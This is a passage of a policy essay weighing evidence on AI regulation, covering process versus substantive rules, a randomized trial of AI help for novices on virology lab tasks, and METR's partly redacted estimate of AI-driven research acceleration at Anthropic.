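Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, as a labeling law requires food companies to list nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes registering powerful models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

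The tobacco comparison, like many AI stories, suffers from selective memory. People remember the cases in which delay was disastrous and rarely write books about feared harms that never arrived, so these examples cannot show how often waiting is a mistake. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of registration "practically negligible" without estimating it. But their case for process rules does not depend on tobacco, because without reporting rules, companies decide which failures the public hears about, and a demand for more evidence then gives them a reason to disclose less.

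The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policies and also call for incident reporting. They differ more over whether governments should require such reporting now. A simple calculation explains why the cost of a rule matters. If a rule costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth having when the probability p of that loss satisfies

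p > C / L

Suppose a harm would cost $10 billion. A $50 million reporting rule that prevented it would be worthwhile if the chance of the harm were above 0.5%, while a $5 billion ban would need a chance above 50%. These figures are invented, and a reporting rule alone rarely prevents a disaster. But it can improve estimates of how likely the harm is, which a ban on the activity might make harder to learn.

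### Novices in a laboratory

Many officials and companies worry that chatbots could help people without training make biological weapons. Models score well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

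Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most capability claims lack a fair comparison like this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were too high, whereas Todd found errors in the opposite direction. People may underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate how much a high-scoring model helps a beginner with hands-on work.

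The result is weaker evidence than "no effect" suggests, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would still have had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect. If AI made no difference, that chance would be about 95%. The likelihood ratio favouring no effect over a doubling is therefore only about 0.95 / 0.64 = 1.5. The ratio favouring no effect over a tripling, which the trial had a 27% chance of missing, is about 3.5.

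Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

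A policymaker can reasonably use the trial to reject the claim that chatbots of mid-2025 turned beginners into virologists. It would be a mistake to use it to judge the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer, or a trained biologist's use of any model. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is most useful as a baseline for later ones. A government could fund a repeat every year with current models, and either enrol more people or choose tasks that more of them can finish. It could also publish beforehand how large an increase in participants' success would lead to stricter safeguards.

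### The evidence Anthropic blacked out

The evidence about faster research at Anthropic is recent, but outsiders cannot check most of it. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

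Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published findings. METR's team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data. Its public estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores that rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

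The claim became broader as people repeated it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The opening omitted the original limit to well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between those tasks and wider abilities uncertain.

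Forecasts built on the figure can magnify its errors. Cotra reasons that if progress doubled while computing power grew at its old pace, improvements in methods must have sped up two to three times. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to those improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Because of the squaring, a modest uncertainty about the increase in progress becomes a large uncertainty about the increase in labour.

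Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. These reports add little evidence, because programmers in METR's earlier trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how Anthropic worded the survey behind that number. The rest of the post's title says the author would "radically shorten" their forecasts if the claim were true. It is a good habit to decide how much a claim would matter if true before judging whether it is true.

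The dispute over Anthropic's own safety threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, shows why the missing evidence matters. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, as Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold,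 based on what it expected from future models. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no published measurement could have distinguished 1.97 from 2.

A policymaker can treat METR's conclusion as the testimony of a well-placed witness. METR took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions, although it acknowledged that this might lose it future access. That testimony is too weak to support a rule that assumes AI will keep doubling its pace, but it justifies asking for the rest of the evidence. Casper and colleagues propose that developers give authorities unredacted documents and publish redacted ones, which would protect trade secrets. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a journalist's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

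Officials could also ask METR to repeat the measurement on a fixed date, using harder tests because Anthropic's models are close to the top score on many of the current ones. Waiting for several years of public data would be a poor substitute, because if AI is speeding up AI research, the models will have changed greatly before those data exist.
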